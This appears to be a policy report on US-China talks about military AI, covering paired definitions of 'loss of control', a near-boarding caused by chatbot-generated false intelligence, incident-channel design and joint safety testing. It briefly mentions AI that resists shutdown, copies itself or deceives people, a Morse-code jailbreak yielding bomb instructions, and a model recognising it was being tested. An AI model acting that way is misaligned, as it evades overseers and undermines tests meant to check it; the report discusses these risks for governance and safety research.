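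Neither Chinese class seems to cover a missile that searches for its own target after launch and can't be recalled, but doesn't learn. Negotiators would have to settle the status of such missiles separately.

No government backs either definition of **meaningful human control**. The American one comes from a paper by the scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, while the Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Chinese authors say the phrase is not an official military term and give their own understanding of it.

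The definitions differ on when the human has to act and what the human has to know. An officer might establish that only enemy warships are in a patch of sea, then fire a well-tested missile that chooses one of them. That could satisfy the American definition but would fail the Chinese one, because nobody confirms the chosen ship before the missile hits it. Another operator might approve every target on a screen that shows the software's label but no evidence. That operator confirms each strike, as the Chinese definition requires, but lacks the information required by the American one. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship during the Iran war resembled this second case, because the people preparing to act could not see that their report came from a chatbot.

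A related entry could mislead officers in a crisis. The Chinese list defines "target confirmation" as a step that the AI system performs, including a check that the target is lawful to attack. The American entry for the same term lists steps from Pentagon targeting doctrine and does not assign them to AI. If a Chinese officer reported that a target had passed confirmation, an American might wrongly assume that a person had looked at it.

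**Loss of control.** The latest entry matters most for the new incident channel. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese version, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), after finding no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. The first of Li's two alternative definitions covers any system that fails to operate as intended, which is much broader than anything in the American entry. If a software fault sent a naval drone off course and its crew brought it back a minute later, Li would count that as a loss of control. The American experts would probably call it a malfunction. Their examples of causes are deception, self-improvement, self-replication and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not want.

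Li also includes a case in which terrorists use an AI model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Americans usually call that misuse, because the model does what its user asks. So a Chinese warning of a "loss of control" could refer to a stray drone, a terrorist plot or a system that resists shutdown, and an American duty officer would prepare differently for each. The glossary doesn't establish which meaning is right, but an officer who had read both entries would know to ask which one was meant.

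### What "strategic stability" costs

Trump and Xi adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" in Beijing in May 2026 without agreeing on what it covers. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*. In Washington, "strategic stability" often means reducing the risk of war between rival powers. The White House linked the phrase to fairness, reciprocity and a list of trade deals, while Foreign Minister Wang Yi linked it to keeping competition within proper limits and respecting China's "core interests", the first of which is Taiwan. The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan.

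The Chinese reading may be broader still. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the new phrase extends strategic stability beyond nuclear war and arms races to politics, economics, technology and global governance, according to China Policy's *Constructive strategic stability explained*.

The American experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had already defined strategic stability more narrowly, as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force first. AI could affect this directly, for instance if better surveillance made one side's nuclear submarines easier to find. Under this definition, an American sale of missiles to Taiwan might or might not disturb stability, and a ban on selling AI chips to China would hardly affect it. In Beijing's broader usage, either could breach the understanding the two presidents reached.

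Liu calls the ambiguity mutually useful, and it probably did help both leaders to leave Beijing with a success, but it could cause problems later. According to China's published account of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, 2026, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship under this name. American officials could bring proposals on hotlines and nuclear risk, only to find that their Chinese counterparts want to begin with Taiwan or export controls. Each side could then accuse the other of backing out of something the other had never meant to accept. If an incident involving military AI occurred in the meantime and one government complained that it had "damaged strategic stability", the other would learn very little from that phrase about what had caused the alarm.

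### Thailand and the scientists' dialogues

In May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva, another unofficial group met in Thailand. For *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, DefenseScoop interviewed two of the American participants beforehand: Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked not to be named. The article does not identify the organisers. Around 2020 the group had been drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. It had the same trouble as the Brookings-Tsinghua teams. Shanahan said the two sides talked past each other until they put their definitions in print.

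The group then moved on to testing. In one exercise, a weapon from "Green-Land" killed a pilot from another imaginary country because its algorithm made an error. The players concluded that nobody would believe Green-Land's apology unless it could already point to serious safety standards and openness about how it had prepared the system, so they drafted guidelines on testing and on investigations after an accident. Neither country would let the other's investigators inspect its wreckage, so the draft had to address how a country could convince a rival that it had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed it.

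These conversations sometimes became unpleasant. The former official recalled a Chinese participant suggesting, perhaps as a joke, that a 75 per cent safety level would be enough, and asking whether the cost was "one dead American". The Americans hoped to finalise the standards in Thailand and planned to discuss AI and chemical and biological weapons next. The interviews took place before the Thailand meeting, so they show what the Americans wanted from it but not whether the Chinese accepted the text.

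The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together computer scientists instead of security experts, and the participants do agree on joint statements. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, convenes them. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) counts five sessions since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) records that the 2023 statement called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and said governments should be able to shut down any system that crosses agreed red lines. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants named five red lines, including AI that copies itself without permission and AI that helps to develop weapons. The Shanghai session in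 July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people.

The signatories include Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, notes that some company representatives also signed the Beijing statement. But the statements cover advanced AI in general and give navies no guidance on when a drone may fire. They also don't bind the companies or the governments.

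### Has an idea reached an official text?

Critics of unofficial talks can cite a US-China Track 2 dialogue whose points, Jiang (2026) concludes, did not appear in what the two governments agreed. The dialogue had warned about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, where one side might mistake spying for preparation for a nuclear strike. The China Focus essay attributes such failures on the American side partly to limited contact between the people who attend these dialogues and those who brief Congress on competition with China. It adds that no procedure carries the glossary's definitions into the work of the US standards agency, NIST. Chinese institutes are closer to their government, but that may make American readers doubt their independence.

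The clearest success of the unofficial talks may be the promise on human control over nuclear weapons that the two presidents made in Lima in November 2024. Two months later, Kahl said that the Brookings-Tsinghua teams had found they agreed on this aim, and that they were proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and credited the glossary for the promise.

The promise was already US policy, so only China's position changed in Lima. The timing is consistent with the unofficial talks having contributed to that change. If they did, it was most likely because Chinese scholars could then tell the foreign ministry, for example, that American experts regarded the promise as a safety measure and not a trap. That is plausible given the research CISS does for the ministry. No Chinese official has publicly confirmed it, and every public claim of credit comes from people who ran or funded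 the talks.

Two other claims are weaker. An anonymous American participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the results of the 2023 summit without Track 2, because officials first needed to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. The participant offered no document to support this. Hass and Chan report in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that "security and threats from nonstate actors" appeared on the agenda for the Beijing summit in 2026, three months after the Munich session on terrorists and criminals. But the US Treasury had its own reasons to worry about hackers using powerful models, and nobody has traced the agenda item to Munich.

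The glossary has so far had no visible effect on official wording. American and Chinese experts had already published paired definitions of "loss of control" when the governments announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but the announcement used neither. The following month, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, argued in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue matters because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top". Officials in those talks could save a good deal of time by starting with the glossary's two lists.

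## The case for starting with talks, warning channels and limited promises

Many American specialists on military AI, and some of their Chinese counterparts, want the two governments to begin with talks, a warning channel and a few narrow promises. They think the most immediate danger is a crisis in which one side misreads an action by the other side's AI. The two governments can reduce that danger without sharing technology, because an officer deciding whether to fire back needs to know what the other side intended rather than how its software works.

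In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published shortly before the Beijing summit, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler call military AI the most tractable AI issue between the two countries because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. Their interests diverge more on other AI questions, since their companies compete for markets and Beijing's use of AI against dissidents makes misuse hard to discuss. Stokes and Remler don't expect the two countries to settle their disagreements. At best, they write, talks can keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders stop a slide into war.

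### How one side could misread the other

CNAS gives the examples of an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target and an autonomous drone ship from one country colliding with one from the other. If an American drone ship steered into a Chinese one in the South China Sea, the cause could be a software fault, jammed navigation or a commander's order to ram. When crewed ships come too close, their officers can radio each other to explain, but a drone ship has nobody aboard to answer.

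The Chinese commander has to guess which of the three it was. The drone's radar track may look the same in each case, so the commander will go by context, such as how tense the week has been and what the Americans did last time. In a quiet month, a fault is the natural guess. If China is holding large exercises around Taiwan and American ships are shadowing them, the commander will find ramming much easier to believe, so the same software fault is more dangerous in a crisis.

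An encounter in June 2026 had some of this ambiguity. According to TWZ's *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*, a small uncrewed boat called the Lightfish came close enough to a Chinese guided-missile destroyer near the Philippines to film it. The boat belonged to Seasats, a Californian start-up, not the US Navy, but the destroyer's crew may have had no way to tell. The Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war* reports that both governments responded officially to the encounter, although the boat was no larger than a car.

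The time available depends on the event. A cyberattack can do damage in seconds, while forces preparing to board a slow cargo ship may have hours. Military AI tends to shorten these intervals. Schuler reports that in January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, in which AI would support decisions from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Chinese commanders who expect American strikes to follow within minutes will be less willing to wait for an explanation.

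Definitions, notices and calls help at different times. The two navies could agree months ahead what a drone ship should do, and what signal it should send, when it loses contact with its operator, so that a commander would recognise the fault on sight. If one side gave a week's notice of drone ship tests in a certain area, odd manoeuvres there would cause less alarm. A call helps only after a collision and before the order to respond, and only if the news reaches the person who gives that order.

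The case for these measures assumes that neither government wants a conflict. If one is looking for a pretext to start one, better information about the other's intentions won't stop it.

### What the cargo-ship case supports

The Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded during the Iran war is a test case for this reasoning. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The false intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring.

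The evidence is decent, but all of it comes from anonymous sources. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and no official had confirmed the story on the record when CNN published it. One source called the intelligence "entirely false", but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders have to take the sources' word that the chatbot was wrong.

The claim that the episode "almost started a war" is even weaker, because it is one person's judgment and depends on what China would have done after a boarding. Neither Schuler nor The Straits Times reports any Chinese reaction or says whether Beijing noticed the aircraft. Officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* warn more generally that mishaps with military AI could lead to "catastrophic miscalculations".

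The Americans misread the cargo, and once armed Americans were on deck, Beijing could have misread American motives. If the cargo was harmless, Chinese officials could have found that out quickly and known that the American accusation was false. A deliberate lie would have been a much more obvious explanation than a chatbot's mistake, which would have sounded like an excuse.

An incident channel would have done little about the first misreading. The Americans could not warn anyone about an error they had not yet found, and when they found it, they called off the boarding before it began. They could have used the channel earlier to ask Beijing what was on board, but they would have had little reason to trust the answer, and asking would have given the crew time to change course. The channel would have mattered if officials had discovered the mistake ten minutes into the boarding.

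The most direct remedy for the first misreading was a single American standard for checking what AI systems produce. CNN found that American military and intelligence organisations have no such standard and use different AI systems and safety procedures. Washington could write one without talking to China, so the case is stronger evidence of the danger than of a channel's ability to remove it. Supporters of a channel can fairly answer that no standard will catch every error, and that when one gets through, only Washington can tell Beijing what happened.

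### What the advocates propose

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, set out a design for a permanent body on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It would have four jobs:

- writing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
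- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Each government would appoint representatives to lead a coordinating group, which would oversee several military and civilian subgroups. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Godek and Elmgren borrow the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They want existing defence channels, including the telephone link between the two defence ministries, to cover military AI in the physical world, such as drones and missiles, rather than a new military line.

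They would also introduce the parts in phases. They read past dialogues as showing that Washington and Beijing can keep talking about shared risks when the two meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both see some use in the talks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also stress regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit whose work includes crisis communications, and they wrote as the September summit ended.

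*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by Brookings in July, proposes something more limited, a regular exchange of technical practices among experts in government agencies. The exchange would cover a short list of risks from advanced models: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures. Reliability failures include hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots produce with apparent confidence, so testers from the two countries might compare ways to catch the kind of error that nearly led to the boarding. The proposal would keep export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

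MacCarthy and Schonander insist that the dialogue should not be a negotiation. They follow Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in calling for "parallel" action, in which each side takes precautions that make sense for it anyway. They see the 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as an example, because neither president made that control conditional on the other's agreement and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. Such understandings may emerge from the talks, but MacCarthy and Schonander would not make even shared norms a goal.

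Other specialists find this too timid, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite two of them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought Triolo's idea was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments announced an incident channel, which is part of such a mechanism, but no red lines.

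CNAS puts more weight on promises. Stokes and Remler wanted Trump to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons, then have experts work out what that means in practice. They also wanted the talks to cover conventional weapons, where AI already helps to plan strikes. Over time, the two armed forces could move towards norms, starting from the principles in the American-led Political Declaration, which 54 other countries now support. Stokes (2025) had earlier suggested bringing other nuclear powers into the promise and working out how to verify it. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, reported by Reuters, is right, the leaders have since extended the principle of human involvement to conventional operations without the expert work that was supposed to define it.

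Some of that work is under way unofficially. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from September 2026, an American and a Chinese author each give a view of the steps their countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Agreeing on uses may be easier than agreeing on what "human control" means, since the two sides' experts define it differently. For example, negotiators could approve software that sorts satellite images and reject software that orders a strike on a nuclear submarine without first settling how closely a person must supervise the systems in between.

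Xiao Qian of Tsinghua takes a similar approach in the set of papers that Sisson introduced. Xiao supports Sisson's idea of ranking the risks of military AI, because such academic and technical discussion can reduce misperceptions before officials have to bargain. Xiao also wants each country to define its national security red lines and recognise the other's. That could be much harder than ranking risks, because China's red lines might well include support for Taiwan, which Washington would not recognise as a red line.

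### What an incident channel has to settle

The governments have announced the channel but not its rules, so most of its design is undecided. The threshold for an alert may be the hardest part to settle. Bessent's September proposal referred to national security events. If that means events that have already done serious harm, nobody would report a near miss like the one with the cargo ship. If the threshold is very low, officers will get so many messages that they stop reading them carefully.

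The governments could also base the alert threshold on how an incident affects the other side rather than on what caused it. A duty officer usually knows that aircraft are heading for a Chinese ship long before anyone knows whether a chatbot was to blame. If alerts had to wait until investigators confirmed an AI failure, most would arrive too late to be useful.

Staffing the line depends partly on who has the relevant information. In the cargo-ship case, an analyst in Special Operations Command produced the false report, while Central Command is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, and trade officials negotiated the new channel. A warning would have had to pass between organisations in Washington before going to Beijing, where it is night for much of the American working day. Whoever staffs the line needs the authority to send a first message without clearing it with several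 departments, and the phone numbers of commanders who can act on a reply.

An incident line also needs people with similar expertise at both ends. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 Geneva meeting went badly partly because Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation moved to politics and trade. They worried this would happen again because of a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. A similar mismatch on an incident line could waste minutes if, for example, an American engineer reported that a drone had lost its navigation signal and a Chinese political officer asked why it was there in the first place.

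Deadlines involve a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Within minutes, a sender can probably say only that something has gone wrong, where it is, and that nobody ordered it. The cause may take weeks to find. It would help to have a short first message, a quick acknowledgement from the other side and a fuller account later. The first message will sometimes be wrong, so the rules should let the sender correct it without the other side treating the correction as proof of a lie.

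The governments also have to decide what a warning obliges each side to do. The sender could promise to recall the system or switch it off if possible. The receiver could promise to pass the message to its commander on the scene. A promise to hold fire would be a much bigger step, and no commander is likely to accept it while a missile is in the air.

Confidentiality matters after an incident because Washington and Beijing would each hesitate to make an admission that the other could publish. Godek and Elmgren's post-incident review would let the two sides go through the details in private. Either side should also be able to use the line to ask questions. If Chinese officials had noticed American aircraft closing on the ship, a question from them might have prompted the recheck of the intelligence sooner.

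### Could a rival use the channel to lie or stall?

One objection is that either country could use the line to disguise an attack. China, for example, could send drones to test an American ship's defences, call to say they had malfunctioned, and watch how the Americans respond while they wait. An officer who knows this may ignore honest warnings.

The value of a call depends on how often an attacker would make a false one. Suppose that after the two drone ships collide, a Chinese officer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance the Americans did it on purpose. Suppose also that the Americans call after 80 per cent of genuine accidents. With these made-up numbers, the officer should reason as follows.

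| How often the Americans would call after a deliberate collision and claim an accident | Chance it was deliberate if they call | Chance it was deliberate if they don't call |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 16% | 87% |
| 40% of the time | 43% | 82% |
| 80% of the time | 60% | 60% |

In the first row, 60 of every 100 such collisions are deliberate, and 6 of those come with a false call. The other 40 are accidents, and 32 of those come with an honest call. So 6 of the 38 calls, or 16 per cent, are lies. In the last row, a lying government calls as often as an honest one, so the officer learns nothing from the call.

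A channel full of lies is therefore useless, but it does little harm as long as the officer knows how unreliable it is and nobody has promised to hold fire on receiving a warning. False warnings are also harder to get away with if senders include facts the other side can check. If the Americans say their drone has malfunctioned and turn the rest of the group around, Chinese radar operators can see whether the drones actually turn. A government that lies also damages a line it may need for its own accidents. That won't deter a government that has decided to start a war, so commanders should give a warning much less weight when it accompanies a large movement of forces than when it concerns one stray drone.

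Once the two sides get used to calling, silence becomes alarming (last column of the table). But a government may be silent because it doesn't yet know that its own system has made a mistake. The Americans were in this position for part of the cargo-ship episode. This is another reason to let the other side ask questions, and to allow first messages that admit uncertainty.

A side could stall during an incident or over years of talks. During an incident, it might ask for another hour to investigate while its ship gets away. A warning need not oblige the receiver to wait, so the receiver can set its own limit. Over the longer run, critics fear that Beijing would keep talking to gain time or concessions, and CNAS itself says that China's poor compliance with earlier deals, such as the 2015 cybersecurity agreement, calls for vigilance. Stokes and Remler reply that diplomats can use talks to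 state firmly how the United States would respond to particular acts, which may strengthen deterrence. They add that if China walks out or grandstands, other countries will see which side acted responsibly.

MacCarthy and Schonander's approach deals better with the worry about delay. If each side tests its own systems and keeps its own safeguards whatever the other does, Beijing can't hold up American precautions by dragging out the talks. An incident channel is harder to protect from delay because it works only if the other side answers.

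## The case for joint technical research on shared dangers

If the United States and China each test their own AI and keep their own safeguards, they need tests that work. Supporters of technical cooperation say that tests of advanced AI often don't work, and that officials who only talk will soon run out of things to discuss. Two delegations can quickly agree that AI should be reliable, but to get further they need a way to measure reliability, and neither country has a good one for the most capable systems.

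Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that even the leading AI scientists in both countries don't know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. Testers sometimes miss simple failures. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after the model's release. A newer problem is that some models can recognise a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output often mentioned that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence that the model pursued the goals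 its makers intended.

Negotiators also lack this knowledge. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said in October 2026 that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI, partly because the data needed for negotiations don't exist, China Daily reported. Applying the promise on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would also require research. Before anyone could say whether a person was properly involved in a strike, researchers would have to find out, for example, how often operators catch a wrong identification that the software rates as high confidence.

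Castro (2025) argues in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* that the two countries can do joint research, report incidents and stage mock attacks on AI systems without adopting the same laws.

### Papers that Americans and Chinese write together

The finding that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2022, which Bucknall and colleagues cite. They produced their own figures for AI safety using the Emerging Technology Observatory's Country Activity Tracker database. They calculated how often researchers in each other country contributed to safety papers by researchers in the United States. A paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

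By this measure, China was the most common foreign partner on American safety papers from 2017 to 2022, though most of those papers had no foreign co-author. The count is based on where authors work and gives minor and major papers equal weight. It also stops before the later rounds of American export controls, so it doesn't measure how well the collaboration has survived them.

### Four risks and four areas of research

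Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research rivals could share at an acceptable risk. The usual research security checks rarely consider what is peculiar to AI. The paper sets out four risks:

- The work might make the world's most capable AI more capable still, even though its aim was safety.
- It might help the rival catch up, which matters most to the country in the lead.
- It might expose other secrets, such as how a country protects its digital infrastructure.
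- It might give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

The authors then rate four areas of research against each risk.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
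| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The paper finds verification methods and protocols more suitable for cooperation than the other two areas. It doesn't rule those out, and it rates no risk worse than moderate. The ratings are judgments, not measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits.

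Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as a company's statement that it trained a model on a certain set of data or used a certain amount of computing power. The checker needn't discover anything else about the model, so a rival learns little. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what countries could see when they flew over each other's territory, by requiring certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre might still notice its security systems, and a partner who helped write the checking software could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

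Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting an AI incident or for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They rate well as a subject for joint research because writing them mostly involves recording common knowledge. Governments can still distort them for political ends, for example by using international standards to favour their own companies.

Infrastructure, which includes shared computers and software for safety research, scores worse because a computing cluster that can run safety experiments can also train a weapon-design model. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, score worse mainly because some require secret knowledge of weapons or computer networks.

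These ratings support joint research less than they seem to. If the problem is that nobody knows how to test advanced AI, writing protocols won't solve it, and the research that might solve it falls under evaluations, which carry higher risks. Verification is the exception, because it still needs research that can be done at fairly low risk. Existing methods for proving that software meets a specification don't yet work on language models, and methods for checking computing use are at an early stage.

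### A cyberattack test, done jointly and in parallel

Researchers from the two countries could develop a common test of whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. In an uplift study, two groups would try to break into practice networks, one with the model's help and one without, and the researchers would compare how far each got. They could also let the model attack the networks by itself. Bengio and colleagues list harder cyber tests among their priorities, noting that new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent.

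The first risk, of advancing AI everywhere, is small here because a test measures ability without adding to it. However, developers may start training their models to score well on a test once it becomes well known.

A bigger worry is that joint research could help a rival catch up. Testers have to draw the best possible performance out of a model, or they will underestimate the danger. The techniques for doing this, known as elicitation, can also make the model better at hacking for anyone who uses them. Bucknall and colleagues give the harmless example of telling models to "think step by step", which greatly improved their results on many tasks. Some developers later built the instruction into their products. An American tester who shared an equally effective technique for finding software flaws would be giving China a capability.

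The test could also expose secrets, because a realistic practice network imitates a real one. If the Americans modelled theirs on a power company, their Chinese partners would learn something about how American power companies set up their computer networks. Joint testers might also need access to each other's unreleased models, which a partner could copy or tamper with. Bucknall and colleagues think a partner would be unlikely to do either completely undetected.

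Parallel research avoids most of these problems, because each side would test its own models on its own networks. Bengio and colleagues list the contents of a good test report, including the system's version, the setting, the task, the elicitation procedure and the definition of success. A report on cyber tests shared with a rival would have to describe the elicitation procedure only in outline.

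The drawback of separate tests is that their results are hard to compare. If an American model breaks into six of ten American practice networks and a Chinese model breaks into three of ten Chinese ones, the Chinese model may be weaker, the Chinese networks may be harder to break into, or the Chinese testers may be worse at drawing out their model's full abilities. A government could also report a false score.

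| | Parallel research | Joint research |
|---|---|---|
| What each side hands over | The outline of the test beforehand, scores afterwards | Practice networks, code, elicitation methods, perhaps access to models |
| Can the results be compared? | Only roughly | Yes, because both teams run the same test |
| Main danger | A false or incomplete report | Passing on hacking skills and details of real networks |
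| If one side walks out | The other carries on | The work stops, and the partner keeps what it has learned |

The two teams could get some of the benefits of both by starting with a model that anyone can download and testing it separately on the same invented networks. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones, so this would be a fairly realistic trial. If both teams found that the model broke into about four of ten networks, each would have some reason to trust the other's methods when they went on to test their secret models. If one team got seven and the other three, the more successful team would probably know something about elicitation that the other didn't, and would have to decide whether to share it. The teams would also need new networks regularly, since models may be trained on published test material, which would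 inflate their scores.

For cyberattacks, this seems better than full joint research. The two sides could still work together on the software that runs tests, which Bucknall and colleagues consider less sensitive than the tests themselves. Song and colleagues describe a way for testers to evaluate a model without seeing inside it or revealing to its developers which tests they run. They say such systems are possible, but engineers still have to build efficient ones and decide how much access each test requires.

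### Where the two countries' documents agree

Joint research on a danger also requires both countries to see it as one. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, that each country had written mainly for its own use. The documents, collected in April 2024, included government orders, technical standards, draft laws and company reports. Researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original and marked each passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, 241 Chinese and 189 American in total. They sorted these with an adapted version of AGORA, a classification from Georgetown University. Two authors then separately judged the overlap in each category and settled their disagreements by discussion.

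| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplained results; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Tests; mock attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

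Both countries want developers to test their models, but they have tended to look for different things. A safety test from a Chinese state-linked institute classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked how much a model adds to what someone could do without it. In a joint study of chemical weapons, Chinese testers might therefore check whether the model refuses to print a recipe, while the Americans would check whether it helps anyone follow one. A model could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one if it refused to give the recipe but gave good advice on buying equipment.

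The study is a useful list of subjects, but weaker evidence of what the governments would accept. About 85 per cent of the American passages come from the executive branch, while nearly half of the Chinese ones come from companies. Some of the overlap may therefore be between the US government and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, rather than between the two governments. Many of the American passages come from Biden's order, which is no longer in force. Siddiqui, who also co-led the Bucknall paper, works at the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that convenes the scientists' dialogues, and so has a professional interest in cooperation. The study acknowledges that a subject the two countries agree on isn't necessarily the one most worth discussing.

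### Proposals to begin with testing

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment wants the two governments to start with tests for extreme risks. Singer compares these to crash tests for cars, but points out that AI tests are mostly unstandardised, and that developers update models and users discover new abilities after release. Singer thinks talks have a better chance now than in Geneva in 2024 because Chinese laboratories have begun to do similar work. Shanghai AI Lab ran its own tests, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled Anthropic's.

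Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave. The two sides would not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model, or any specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Singer also wants American companies to help officials see where a discussion might give away secrets, while allowing for the companies' own interests.

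Sheehan, also at Carnegie, makes a similar proposal and adds a reason for it that doesn't depend on trust. Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger seriously, but they can soon tell from a technical conversation whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Such a conversation wouldn't prove that China will act, but it would help Americans predict what it might do. At the Brookings event in October 2026, according to China Daily, Sheehan suggested exchanges on how to test for loss of control, how to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested, and how to build sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model.

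Under both Carnegie proposals, the two countries would exchange testing practices but still do most of the research separately. China may be willing to go further. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI capabilities that could cause serious harm. The think tank wanted a working group of officials, scientists and companies to explore what the phrase meant, and wanted Washington to coordinate with its allies before seriously considering any joint arrangement.

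Scientists from both countries have already helped write a research agenda, the Singapore Consensus. The first version came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its planning committee included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. The second followed a May 2026 meeting with participants from 13 countries. Its contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

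The 2026 edition divides safety research into four parts: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling them in use, and preparing society for failures. It also identifies areas of "mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. On testing for dangerous capabilities, Song and colleagues had already written that a country may want to warn others if it discovers that a new model could help criminals everywhere, but that methods for drawing out more of the dangerous ability could be too sensitive to share. Bengio and colleagues add research on hardware that would let companies or even states prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing their secrets.

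The agenda shows that experts can agree on what to study, but it does not set up a joint laboratory or project. The 2025 contributors took part as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers or governments to anything.

### How far the proposals reach into military systems

None of these proposals includes joint research by the two armed forces. Siddiqui and colleagues would limit talks on technical standards to the safety of commercial products. They would leave national security to official dialogue, where their concern is the dangerous abilities of general models and their spread to non-state groups, not weapons. Wasil and Durgin found that experts in both countries describe extreme risks in similar terms, but left military applications to later studies.

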